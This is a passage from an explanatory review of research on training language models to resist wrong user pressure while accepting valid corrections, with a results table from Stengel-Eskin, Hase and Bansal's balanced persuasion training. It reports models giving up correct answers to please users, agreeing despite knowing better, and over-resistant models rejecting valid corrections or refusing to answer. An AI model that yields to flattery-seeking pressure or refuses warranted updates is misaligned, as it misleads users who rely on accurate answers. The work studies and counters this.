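Lee also trained a classifier on the model's internal activity to predict which wrong answers the model would correct. The classifier helped predict which right answers the model would abandon when replies were short, but with long replies it didn't improve on predictions from the model's initial confidence. The component analysis by Ma and colleagues measured an immediate choice between two answers, so it may overstate the overlap in a model that has room to reason. But the model in Lee's study corrected its answers without being given evidence, so these corrections are not the same as rational updating.

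### Matching each example of firmness with one of change

*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) is the best test of what better-chosen examples can do. The researchers had two models debate trivia questions and generated several possible replies at each turn. A reply scored higher if it and the conversation that followed contained more correct answers. Two replies from the same turn formed a preference pair, which could reward either keeping a right answer or giving up a wrong one. To balance the two kinds, the researchers discarded surplus pairs that rewarded resistance.

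They then tested the models on new debates, half of which called for resistance and half for acceptance. The table gives the percentage handled correctly.

| Model | Training | Resisted a wrong answer | Accepted a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 27.1 | 59.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Resistance only | 54.7 | 19.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Balanced | 61.7 | 60.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | None | 54.5 | 61.5 |
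| Llama-3.1-70B | Resistance only | 50.7 | 13.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Balanced | 80.4 | 68.7 |

Resistance training made both models reject most valid corrections. The 70-billion-parameter model did not become more resistant on average, partly because some training runs produced models that refused to answer. Balanced training improved resistance and acceptance in both models. In a third model, Mistral-7B, it raised resistance from 25.3% to 53.0% but lowered acceptance from 65.6% to 59.2%.

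A practical test of training data is whether every example that rewards standing firm has a matched example that rewards a change of mind. This test is an inference, supported most directly by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' comparison and also by the results for Llama-3.1-8B on fact checking. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) describes a similar precaution. For each trivia question, its training data has one user who proposes a wrong answer and one who proposes the right answer in the same words, so that the model doesn't learn to disagree every time.

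Equal numbers are probably not enough. In Ma and colleagues' data, pressure always called for firmness and a reference note always called for change, so a model could do well by recognising the wording. A better set for the finance blogger would keep the wording fixed and vary the facts:

- The model gives the correct £1,629, and the blogger argues for £1,500 by adding £50 a year. The model should keep its answer.
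- The model gives £1,500, and the blogger shows the compound-interest calculation. The model should change its answer.

None of these studies tested exactly this kind of matching, and a model trained on balanced examples will still reject a true correction if it assigns that correction a low probability. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues used the probabilities their balanced 8-billion-parameter model assigned to the two answers to predict whether it would switch, with 96% accuracy.

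Ma and colleagues trained only open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' balanced method also worked at 70 billion, and on other question sets it cut the rate at which the model adopted misinformation from 61% to 23%. But they directly measured the model's acceptance of valid corrections only on debates produced in the same way as its training data. The frontier models that Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tested show a similar link between yielding and updating, but the researchers did not train them, so the effect of training such models on matched examples remains untested.
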